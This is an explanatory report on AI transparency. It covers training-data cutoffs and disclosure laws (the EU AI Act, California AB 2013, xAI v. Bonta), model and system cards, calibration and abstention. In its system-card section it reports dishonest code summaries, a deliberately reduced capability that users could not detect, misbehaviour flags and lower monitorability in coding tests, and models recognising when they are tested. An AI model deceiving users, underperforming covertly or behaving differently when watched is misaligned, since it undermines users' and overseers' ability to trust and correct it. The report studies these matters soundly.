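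Reported training cutoffs seem to have become more accurate. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models with 1,713 questions about news events. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a reported cutoff of July 2024 but did much worse on events after September 2023. Claude Sonnet 4, with a reported cutoff of January 2025, did worse on events after February 2023 and worse again on those after December 2024. *FinCutBench* (2026), which tests financial knowledge, finds a smaller gap between reported and measured cutoffs in newer models. For Claude Haiku 5.5, both dates are June 2026. GPT-6 Astra's measured cutoff is about two months later than its reported one.

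Some developers give no cutoff date for their training data, or give one for only part of it. *FinCutBench* found none for four Qwen models. According to *Re-Search* (2026), DeepSeek's public summary gives a date of about May 2025 for some of its data, while an outside audit of DeepSeek-V4-Flash puts the effective cutoff at July 2025.

The engineer can infer from the reported cutoff date that the assistant probably wasn't trained on a timber code published well after it, but not that the assistant will follow the newest code published before it. Asking the assistant for its cutoff won't help much, because the answer can be wrong. GPT-OSS-120B gave its own as September 2021, about two years too early. She would do better to paste the current clause into the prompt.

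### Tests that the model has already seen

Suppose a company advertises that its assistant scored 94% on a professional engineering exam. If the exam questions were in the training data, the score partly measures memorization. Having test questions in the training data is called train-test overlap, and Wan's 2025 index found that no company adequately disclosed its extent.

Some developers report how much their training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate their models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, reports a scan of all their training data for material from 208 tests. The scan flagged any document that shared a run of eight consecutive text units with a test question. The developers then removed the flagged documents for the 18 tests on which they report results. In the part of the data with the most overlap, 0.026% of documents matched. The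 scan can't detect paraphrased or translated questions.

A figure like 0.026% is easy to misread because it is the share of training documents that match test questions, while the reader cares about the share of test questions that have a match. In a dataset of 100 million documents, it would mean 26,000 matches, enough to include every question in many tests. *IronLLM* (2026) more usefully reports how the model's scores changed after its developers removed overlapping questions from the tests, which they found by searching for similar meanings as well as identical wording. Most scores changed by no more than 2.5 points, and several rose slightly. That is reassuring about a score of 94%, though 2.5 points could still reverse the order of two close competitors.

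Even without any overlap, the engineer would have to ask what the exam covered, because she could infer little about performance on timber from a 94% score on steel frames.

### Materials and languages with little data

Bender and Friedman cite studies showing that speech recognition and grammar-tagging software work better for speakers who resemble the people in the training data. Gebru and colleagues describe a similar pattern in three commercial systems that classified faces by gender. The systems were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men, but their error rates on darker-skinned women reached 33%.

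An engineer who learns that timber makes up only 3% of a model's training data has good reason to expect weaker answers about timber, but she doesn't know how much weaker. Three per cent of a million documents is 30,000, which may be plenty, and some of what the model learned from documents about steel, such as how to add up loads, also applies to timber. But the 30,000 documents might be near-identical pages from one manufacturer's catalogue. Similarly, a small share of Vietnamese text suggests that the model may be weaker in Vietnamese, but doesn't show by how much. Such percentages are mainly useful as a reason to ask for separate test results for each subject or language.

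### Open data and closed descriptions

Cheng and colleagues could explain RedPajama's surprising date because its developers had published the data. The researchers built a search index over nearly four trillion text fragments from several training sets. They could trace the result for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to the 20 web crawls in its training data. With the same access, a university or trade association could count the documents on timber joints and publish the count for engineers.

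Closed developers offer much less. OpenAI's statement on its training data, which Shen and colleagues quote, mentions "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. All the main kinds are there, but the quoted passage contains no sizes, shares or dates. It would remain true if OpenAI doubled the number of timber documents or deleted them all. Google's statement is also brief, though it does acknowledge that the data may include copyrighted works and that some of it includes personal or aggregate consumer information. (Both companies published their statements under a California law, AB 2013.)

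Some developers of open models also disclose relatively little. Wan found DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba relatively opaque, although all three release the weights of their main models.

### Why developers withhold details

xAI, the developer of Grok, has sued to block the California law, arguing that it destroys trade secrets and "hands competitors a roadmap". The worry has some basis. Shen and colleagues note that outsiders know little about which data made DeepSeek's R1 model so good at mathematics and coding, and rivals would presumably love to find out. But a rival needs the recipe, with its sources, filters and proportions, while the engineer needs one line about timber. xAI also complains that the law doesn't make clear how the information would help consumers. That is a fair criticism of a vague summary, but it has much less force against a specific one.

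Lawsuits are a more concrete fear. Wan notes that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet may create legal risks for its owner. Even a company that has broken no law might have to pay to defend itself. But the public has little reason to accept this argument, because secrecy also keeps people with valid claims from discovering them. Secrecy also offers limited protection. Shen and colleagues cite an American court ruling, in a case against OpenAI, that let data owners inspect training data. A developer can also disclose what share of its training documents are about timber without naming any books.

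Privacy is a strong reason to withhold raw conversations or medical posts, but a weak reason to withhold totals. Bender and Friedman suggest giving ranges where exact figures might identify someone in a small group, and asking speakers and annotators for permission to publish details about them. Gebru and colleagues mention the dataset of emails from employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Demographic figures are available for the workforce as a whole, but not for individual employees.

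Pushkarna and colleagues warn that too much transparency can expose a system to attack. For example, someone who knows which small websites a developer crawls could plant false load tables on them. The developer can reduce this risk by describing such sources in general terms and giving the full list only to an auditor.

A developer that leaves something out can at least explain why. Participants in Pushkarna and colleagues' research said that "known unknowns" mattered as much to their decisions as known facts, and they wanted to know whether missing information was proprietary or simply unknown. If the share of timber documents is a trade secret, the engineer's company can ask for it under a confidentiality agreement, but if nobody has counted them, the developer will have to do that before it can disclose the share.

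## Laws that require training data summaries and how companies have complied

Since August 2025, the European Union has required AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. California has had a similar rule since January 2026. The EU mainly wanted to help people enforce their copyright and privacy rights, while California's lawmakers wanted consumers to know more about the products they use.

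A single line about timber would satisfy the engineer, but some people need a much more specific answer. Suppose an illustrator of birds has a small portfolio website and posts her best work on a large art-sharing platform. An image generator produces a heron that looks a lot like one of hers, and she wants to know whether the developer trained it on her drawing.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build products on. The company must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the requirement also covers developers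 of free and open-source models. The engineer's assistant may be too specialised to count, but the duty could still apply to any general-purpose model it is built on.

The template is in the European Commission's *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, from July 2025, and has three parts. The first covers who made the model, when it came out, whether they trained it on text, images, audio or video, and roughly how much of each. Developers give these amounts in very wide bands. One runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text), so two developers could tick the same box even if one used ten thousand times as much text as the other.

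The second part, on sources, is the most useful for the illustrator. The developer names the main public datasets it used and says whether it trained on users' data or synthetic data. If it crawled the web, it gives the crawler's name and the collection period. It also has to list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content they supplied. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that developers can say less about data they have licensed.

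In the third part, the developer describes how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. The developer must publish the summary on its website, and everywhere else it distributes the model, by the day the model goes on the EU market.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market on 2 August 2025. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so if it was available in Europe at launch, xAI could wait until the model was two years old to publish its summary. Developers of these older models can also leave gaps if, despite their best efforts, they can't find the information or finding it would be disproportionately hard. They must state and justify each gap in the summary.

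The AI Office gained the power to enforce these requirements on 2 August 2026. It can now fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. That is a serious sum for most companies, but a developer would need annual revenue of $50 billion for the maximum fine to match Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* reports that the Commission won't audit the content itself, but can act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. If a developer left an art platform off its list, the Commission would probably find out only if someone who knew of the omission complained.

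### Who has published a European summary

In March 2026, seven months after the duty began, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviewed the only five summaries that existed, mostly from open-source developers. They included Hugging Face's for its SmolLM model, the Swiss AI initiative's for Apertus, and Microsoft's for Phi, which was the only one to fail the review. The paper found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Some companies had written a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, without using the template.

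Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the leading companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty to publish a summary applied but nobody could enforce it. They also point out that small teams published summaries without much trouble, so cost is a poor excuse for a large company. That seems right, although small open-source teams have much less to lose, because they have often published their data already and face fewer lawsuits from people who might read the summary.

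According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. As part of this, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They included developers that had not published a training data summary and others that had ignored informal questions about copyright. A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request, and then a fine if it ignores that one too.

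Virkkunen did not name the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request. Some developers still had no summary a year after the duty began, but it is less clear which ones, or whether they have published summaries since receiving the letters. DeepSeek does have a summary, the one with the partial cutoff date. The March finding about OpenAI, Google and xAI may be out of date by December.

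The AI Office also has to divide its attention between training data and other issues. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in November about safety incidents, which a regulator will usually find more urgent than an incomplete training data summary.

### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013, signed in September 2024, covers more developers than the European rule. It applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system that Californians can use, whether free or paid, if the system was released since January 2022. Small companies and open models are not exempt, because the law exempts only systems used solely for security, flying aircraft, or national defence. If engineers in Los Angeles could use the structural assistant, its developer would have to publish a training data statement.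 The company that sells the assistant might have to publish one too if it had fine-tuned the model.

The statement must be a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a law blog, reproduces the twelve topics that it has to address:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
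3. the number of data points, for which a range or an estimate will do
4. the types of data points
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the data
7. whether it includes personal information
8. whether it includes aggregate consumer information, meaning information about groups of consumers
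9. whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
10. the collection period, and whether collection is continuing
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the system uses synthetic data

Several of these look like yes-or-no questions, and some of the answers are obvious for a model trained on the open web. Nearly everything people post online is under copyright, so the illustrator learns almost nothing from a "yes" to the fifth. She could learn much more from the first topic, but only if the developer names each source.

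Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that lawmakers did not define how detailed a high-level summary must be and included no penalty. To enforce AB 2013, the state would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that California's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosures.

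### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI posted

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all posted statements about their training data by January 2026. OpenAI wrote one statement for its systems as a whole, so a reader can't tell from it whether an image generator and a chat model learned from different data. According to the statement, OpenAI began collecting data around 2018, a detail missing from the broad list of sources. That date excludes little older material, because a drawing from 2005 could still have been online in 2018.

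Sokhansanj describes the statements from OpenAI and Anthropic as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. Neither company has sued, presumably because such a general statement places little burden on them and may well satisfy the law.

xAI also named broad groups of sources, including public internet data and material from third parties. The statement is in a document called *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which is not an obvious place to look for information about drawings. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company tells the court that it made this "high-level, limited disclosure" as a precaution and that it reveals no trade secrets. By then it had already sued to stop California from demanding more.

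### The case of xAI v. Bonta

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, filed its lawsuit on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The defendant is Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. The company asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. To get one, it had to show among other things that it was likely to win.

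xAI's first claim is that California is taking its property. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court has accepted since 1984 that a trade secret can be property. xAI says its secrets include where its data comes from, how much it has, and how it cleans the data. For example, if most developers collect court rulings from the courts' own websites but one also uses a less obvious archive, requiring that developer to name the archive would let its rivals copy it. xAI also argues that it began investing in its data in early 2023, before the bill was introduced, and so had no reason to expect that it would have to publish these details.

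California replies that the law doesn't require anyone to reveal trade secrets and that xAI hasn't identified a specific one that it would have to publish. Sokhansanj thinks xAI's claim depends heavily on how much detail the state demands. If the attorney general accepts what OpenAI and Anthropic have posted, xAI would have to explain why a similar statement would hurt it more than them. That would be harder because xAI says the statement it has already posted reveals no trade secrets. xAI fears that California will reject that statement as not detailed enough.

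The second claim concerns free speech. The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, and that can include staying silent about facts. How far it protects a company depends on which test the court applies:

| Test | When courts use it | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that single out speech for its content | A compelling interest, and a law tightly fitted to it |
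| Intermediate scrutiny | Much commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* test | Required statements of uncontroversial facts about a product | A reasonable purpose, and no undue burden |

xAI wants strict scrutiny. It relies on a 2024 ruling in favour of X, Elon Musk's social network, against another Californian law, which made social media companies report on how they moderate content. In any case, it argues, AB 2013 would fail even the intermediate test because consumers care about how a model performs and can't judge that from a list of datasets. xAI says that its model cards, which report test results, are more useful.

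The engineer's case partly supports this. She wouldn't learn about the missing earthquake tests from a training data summary, though she could learn about the steel. The illustrator's question is entirely about the data, so no test score would answer it, but she may not count as a consumer.

The state responds that facts which help people choose between products are "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, sided with the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should be lenient toward laws that give people accurate information about products, and that this law doesn't seem to burden xAI unduly.

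Finally, xAI calls the law too vague to obey. The company says it can't tell whether a high-level summary "must be 100 words or 100 pages", and that the law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point".

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He applied the intermediate test to the speech claim and wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from this information. A consumer might, for example, want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. On the vagueness claim, he observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint, and that the twelve topics make it fairly clear what a summary should contain. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) also quotes his criticism that xAI had relied on "generalizations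 and hypotheticals" about the industry.

The ruling was a limited win for California. Bernal found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, of winning on free speech, and left open that evidence might later show high-level summaries to be of limited use to consumers. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI argued on appeal that California had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", and that the judge had merely speculated that the state might come up with a better one.

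California has to show that the summaries are useful if it is to win on free speech, but it helps its trade secrets defence to show that they reveal very little. A specific line like "3% timber" can be useful and still reveal very little, but the statements companies have posted are so general that they support the trade secrets defence much better than the free speech one.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November. The decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief. The district court has paused the rest of the case in the meantime, and the duty to publish remains in force.

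The ruling could still have large effects elsewhere. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry about transparency laws nationwide, including ones not yet passed. Sokhansanj mentions California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover the safety of the most advanced models. If the court decided that a state needs a compelling reason to make developers publish facts about their data, companies could argue that the same standard applies to facts about their safety tests.

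### Could the illustrator find her heron?

Neither law gives the illustrator a right to ask about a particular drawing. She would have to rely on clues, and the European summary contains more of them, if the developer has published one.

| What she wants to know | European summary | Californian statement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer take data from the art platform? | Probably, because large sites are likely to be on the list | Only if the developer names it as a source |
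| Did it take data from her own website? | Probably not, because small sites are unlikely to be on the list | Almost certainly not |
| When did it collect the data? | Yes, for web crawling | Yes, though the period may be long |
| Was the heron in the training data? | No | No |

If the platform is on the European list, she knows that the developer took a good deal of content from it. She still doesn't know whether the crawler reached her page, or whether the developer later removed her drawing as a duplicate or as too small. Web servers usually record which programs visit, so if she or her hosting company has kept the records for her own website, she can search them for the crawler's name and see whether it requested the heron's file. That would be good evidence that the developer had a copy, though not that the developer trained a model on the drawing. If the summary names a public dataset,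 she can try to search that as well.

She could more easily rule out that the model learned from her heron drawing than confirm that it did. If she first posted the drawing in June 2026 and the developer stopped collecting data in March, the model can't have learned from it, unless the image came from a source the developer didn't disclose. Californian statements must also give a collection period, but one like "around 2018 to the present" wouldn't help her rule the drawing out.

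### AB 412 and the right to ask

A second Californian bill, AB 412, which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would come much closer to answering her. It would require developers to record the copyrighted works they knew they had trained on and to reply when a copyright owner asked about a particular work. Such a request is a form of membership query. Amendments limited the right to ask to works on record with the US Copyright Office. Many illustrators never register their drawings, partly because registration costs money, so the bill might not cover the heron drawing.

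Groups representing artists and performers supported the proposed law because owners can't enforce a right if they can't find out whether anyone has infringed it. Technology trade associations opposed it, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that often criticises technology companies. The foundation argued that developers can't use the Copyright Office's records to match a file from the web to a registration, and that only the largest companies could afford to try. The law might therefore have protected big developers, which it was meant to restrain, from smaller competitors.

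That is a strong objection to making developers document every registered work in advance. It is weaker against a duty to answer questions, because the illustrator would supply the drawing and the developer would only have to search for it. A searchable index of several billion images is expensive to build, but the developer has to build it only once, and each search after that costs little. As with text, a search could still miss an altered copy, and a developer that has deleted its training data can't search it at all.

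The trade secrets argument is also weaker here than against AB 2013. A competitor could use a list of sources to decide where to send its own crawlers, but it would learn very little from being told that one drawing of a heron was in the data. A large publisher could learn more by asking about thousands of its works at once, but a limit on the number of requests would slow this down. Confirmation would give the illustrator something to show a lawyer, which may be the main reason developers resist.

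The California Assembly passed AB 412 in 2025, and the Senate then put off its decision until 2026. The European Parliament also wants stronger transparency, along with fair payment for copyright holders, according to the European Commission's (2026) reply to a resolution on copyright and generative AI. An illustrator would need that transparency to show that somebody used her drawing before she could claim payment for it.

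## Stating what a system cannot do

To learn how often her assistant gets timber joints wrong, the engineer needs to know its limitations, meaning the tasks, populations and conditions for which the developer knows or expects it to perform worse, or hasn't tested it. She couldn't work out the error rate from even a complete list of its training data.

### A failure, a gap, a ban and a disclaimer

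People often confuse four kinds of statement, all of which could appear under "Limitations" in the assistant's documentation:

| Kind of statement | Example | What the engineer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Known failure with a measured rate | "The assistant chose too weak a bracket for 12 of 30 timber joints in our tests." | Work out timber joints by hand |
| Untested condition | "We have not tested the assistant on earthquake loads." | Do the earthquake calculation without it |
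| Forbidden use | "You may not use the assistant to design hospitals." | Use something else for hospitals |
| General disclaimer | "The assistant can make mistakes. Check important information." | Check everything equally |

A measured failure rate helps a user decide how carefully to check the system's answers on a task. If it fails 12 times in 30 on timber, she should stop asking it about timber, but if it fails once in 3,000, a quick look might be enough. If a condition hasn't been tested, she has no failure rate to guide that decision.

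A ban on a use may have little to do with performance. The company might forbid hospital design because its insurer won't cover it, even if the assistant designs hospitals as well as it designs warehouses. Reading the ban as evidence of failure would be a mistake, and assuming that every permitted use is safe would be a worse one.

A general disclaimer is true of every product and every engineer. It appears beside answers about both steel and timber, so it gives a user no reason to check the timber answers more carefully. It mainly helps the company, which can point to it if a bracket fails.

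A developer can also make a known failure sound milder by describing it as something else. If its tests found 12 failures in 30, "we have not fully validated timber" is arguably true, but the reader will think that nobody knows how the assistant performs. Here is the disclaimer from the table, rewritten as a limitation that the engineer can act on:

> In tests in October 2026, the assistant chose brackets that were too weak for 12 of 30 timber joints, so timber joints should be calculated by hand. We have not tested the assistant on earthquake loads.

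The new version states the direction of the errors as well as their number. If the assistant had chosen brackets stronger than necessary, the engineer's client would have paid too much, but the school would have been safe.

### Model cards and the average that hides a failure

Model cards were designed to hold this kind of result. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed them as a standard way to report how a trained model performs, so that buyers could compare models on fairness as well as on the usual scores. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) counts nine sections in the proposal. Five cover the model's details, intended use, training data, ethical considerations, and caveats. The other four concern testing:

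- **Factors:** the groups of people, instruments and surroundings that might change the results.
- **Metrics:** what the developer measured, and how it calculated the figures.
- **Evaluation data:** which datasets it used for the tests.
- **Quantitative analyses:** the results for each factor, and for combinations of factors.

Mitchell and colleagues' paper included two completed model cards, one for a smile detector and one for a toxic comment detector. The factors affecting a smile detector's performance might include a person's age, the camera and the lighting.

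The breakdown by factor is the most important part. Suppose the developer of the engineer's assistant tests it on 1,000 joints, in roughly the same proportions as its training data:

| Material | Joints tested | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 880 | 858 | 97.5% |
| Concrete | 90 | 84 | 93% |
| Timber | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 960 | 96% |

The developer could truthfully advertise the assistant as 96% accurate, but a firm that builds only in timber would find it right 60% of the time. Even if the assistant got every timber joint wrong, its overall score would fall only to 94.2%, because the test contains so few.

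Breaking results down by a combination of factors can reveal more. Suppose the assistant got 14 of the 15 timber-to-timber joints right, but only 4 of the other 15 timber joints, which connect timber to steel plates. Nearly all the timber failures are then in joints with steel plates, the type that the engineer's brackets make.

When results are broken down by group, the groups soon become very small. With 30 timber joints, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%, and with 15 the range is wider. A model card should therefore give counts as well as percentages. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that datasets suitable for this kind of breakdown were not yet common, and suggested that future work could use mathematical techniques to protect the privacy of people in small groups.

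The developer also has to choose the right factors. If nobody recorded what each joint connects, the developer can't break down the results that way, and the engineer will see only the 60%.

### What system cards tell ordinary users

A general-purpose model has too many uses to cover in one table. The big laboratories instead publish system cards, which are much longer and mainly cover capability and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, is 319 pages long. A programmer who wants to know what will go wrong in everyday use has to look for it among tests of dangerous capabilities.

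According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a marketing agency's guide for programmers, the card gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, or about one in 22. A programmer who knows this rate can read the changed code instead of trusting the summary. She would also want to know which tasks the rate came from, since a test designed to tempt a model into lying should produce more lies than ordinary work.

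The first version of the card also disclosed that Anthropic had deliberately made Claude less effective at some work on developing advanced AI models, such as designing chips or setting up large training runs. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, pointed out that users wouldn't be able to see when this was happening. Someone whose training pipeline kept failing might have blamed her own design. She could have learned from the card that the restriction existed, but not whether it had affected the answers she got. Two days after publication, Anthropic revised the card to describe a different safeguard, which hands such requests to one of its Opus models.

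Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes safeguards that stop the model from performing certain tasks in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also offers the same model as Claude Mythos 5.1, with a different level of safeguards. So if Fable refuses a biologist's request, the refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. A programmer can't tell from this comparison how often to expect trouble, because the rate could have halved from one in ten or from one in 10,000. OpenAI also discloses that Astra's monitorability, which is how easily overseers can detect misbehaviour, is lower than Sol's. It also discusses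 how far test results can be generalised when a model may recognise that it is being tested, a limitation that affects how much weight a reader can put on every other number in the card.

Error rates for facts are easier to use, provided the reader knows what they are a percentage of. The news site Aigazine reports two rates from the card for an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. It says 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. People read whole responses, and a small error rate per claim adds up over a response. If each claim independently has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with eight claims has about a 6% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.992⁸ ≈ 0.06). An AI system with web access did the grading, so any mistakes it made also affect these figures.

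### How sure the system is

Model cards and system cards describe average performance over many tasks, but the engineer is looking at one bracket. It would help her if the assistant also indicated how likely its recommendation for that bracket was to be right. It could state its confidence, such as "90% sure", abstain (decline to answer because it doesn't know), or answer with a warning.

Expressed confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. Out of every 100 answers that the assistant gives with 90% confidence, about 90 should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a tester sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

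ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose the assistant gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right:

ECE = (100/200) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

On average, then, the stated confidence is off by ten percentage points, but the error is concentrated in the answers the engineer is least likely to check. Answers marked "60% sure" are right 60% of the time, while those marked "90% sure" are right only 70% of the time.

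ECE also ignores the direction of the error. If 90 of 100 answers at 70% confidence had been right, the gap would have been the same size, though an underconfident assistant is much safer than an overconfident one. A perfect score can still be useless. The assistant got 130 of the 200 answers right, so if it had marked every answer "65% sure", its ECE would have been zero, but the engineer would not have known which brackets to check.

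As with accuracy, a good overall figure can hide a bad one for timber. A developer that publishes an ECE should therefore break it down by group as well, and show how much more often the system is right when it expresses high confidence. (Whether people pay attention to a stated confidence is a separate question.)

### Why models guess

If a language model doesn't know the load rating of an obscure bracket, the most useful thing it can do is say so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offers an explanation of why models so often make something up instead.

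Their account has two parts. The first concerns initial training, in which a model learns to predict text. They compare producing true statements with sorting statements into true and false. A model that can't tell the real load rating from a plausible wrong one will sometimes produce the wrong one, so some errors follow from the statistics alone.

The second part explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) sets out the consequence. If the model has a probability p of guessing correctly, then:

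- the expected score for guessing is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- the expected score for abstaining is 0

Guessing scores higher on average than not answering whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even if the model is 99% sure that it is wrong. The same is true for a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Developers who want high scores will therefore end up with models that guess.

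Different scoring would change this. If a wrong answer lost three points, the expected score for guessing would be p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 75%. Below that, the model would do better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues want the organisers of the best-known tests to change their scoring. They think that adding separate tests for hallucination won't be enough, presumably because training a model to be cautious would still lower its rank on the main leaderboards.

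This seems right, but scoring isn't the only cause. Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. New scoring rules for public tests wouldn't change these preferences.

### Teaching a model to abstain

Developers can reward abstention directly. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that rarely abstained and was often wrong. During training, the model earned one point for a correct answer or for expressing uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the trained model abstained 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

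Out of 1,000 of these questions, the original model would have answered about 220 correctly and nearly all the rest incorrectly. After training, it would answer about 180 correctly and 270 incorrectly, and abstain on the other 550. Anyone choosing brackets would be much better off with the trained model, because they would lose about 40 right answers but avoid roughly 500 wrong ones. Still, 60% of the answers it gave were wrong, so a user shouldn't assume an answer is correct just because the model didn't abstain.

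Results were better on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The model abstained on 27.5% of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

With the reward in this experiment, taken alone, a model could earn full marks by never answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead adjusts the value of abstaining. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns 0.3, the model should answer only when it has more than a 30% chance of being right. Across several models and datasets, moderate rewards for abstaining considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance. This worked particularly well for larger models.

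Larger models are not always better at abstaining. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) studies why models answer when they should abstain. Across the ten small open models it compares, the rate of this error ranged from about 13% to 43%. In most families the larger model had the lower rate, but the larger of the two Ministral models had a rate of 38%, compared with 25% for the smaller one.

A system that can recognise a question it can't answer may still be unable to describe its limits in general. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, was wrong by about two years when asked for its knowledge cutoff. A model produces a description of itself in the same way as any other text, and people wrote most of its training data before it existed. If the engineer asks her assistant whether anyone has tested it on earthquake loads, it may well give a fluent but unfounded answer, unless the deployer has put the facts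 into its hidden instructions.

### The disappearing medical disclaimer

Generative AI models have become less likely to include warnings in their medical answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, compared generations of models released from 2022 to 2025. The researchers gave the models 500 medical questions and 1,500 images, with equal numbers of mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions, and searched the output for phrases warning users not to treat it as professional medical advice.

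The share of answers to the medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For the images, the average rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

How much this matters depends on whether the disclaimers were useful. Users who see a general disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" under every answer about a headache or a mole will probably stop noticing it. Models also got better at medicine over these years, so some of the old warnings may have been unnecessary. But the share of answers with a disclaimer also fell to about one in a hundred for mammograms and X-rays, where a missed tumour could kill someone, and it is hard to believe that only one in a hundred of those answers needed a warning.

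Sharma and colleagues recommend that every medical answer carry a disclaimer, with content that depends on the type of question and how serious the case is. Tailoring the disclaimer seems much more valuable than including one in every answer, because a specific warning such as "This image is too blurred to rule out a small fracture, so ask for another X-ray" gives a patient something to do.

### The American rule on clinical decision support

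Doctors and nurses also use software that gives advice without a conversation. For example, a hospital's records system might calculate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alert a nurse when the risk is high. Such software is called clinical decision support, and since January 2025 American rules have required developers to disclose a good deal about it.

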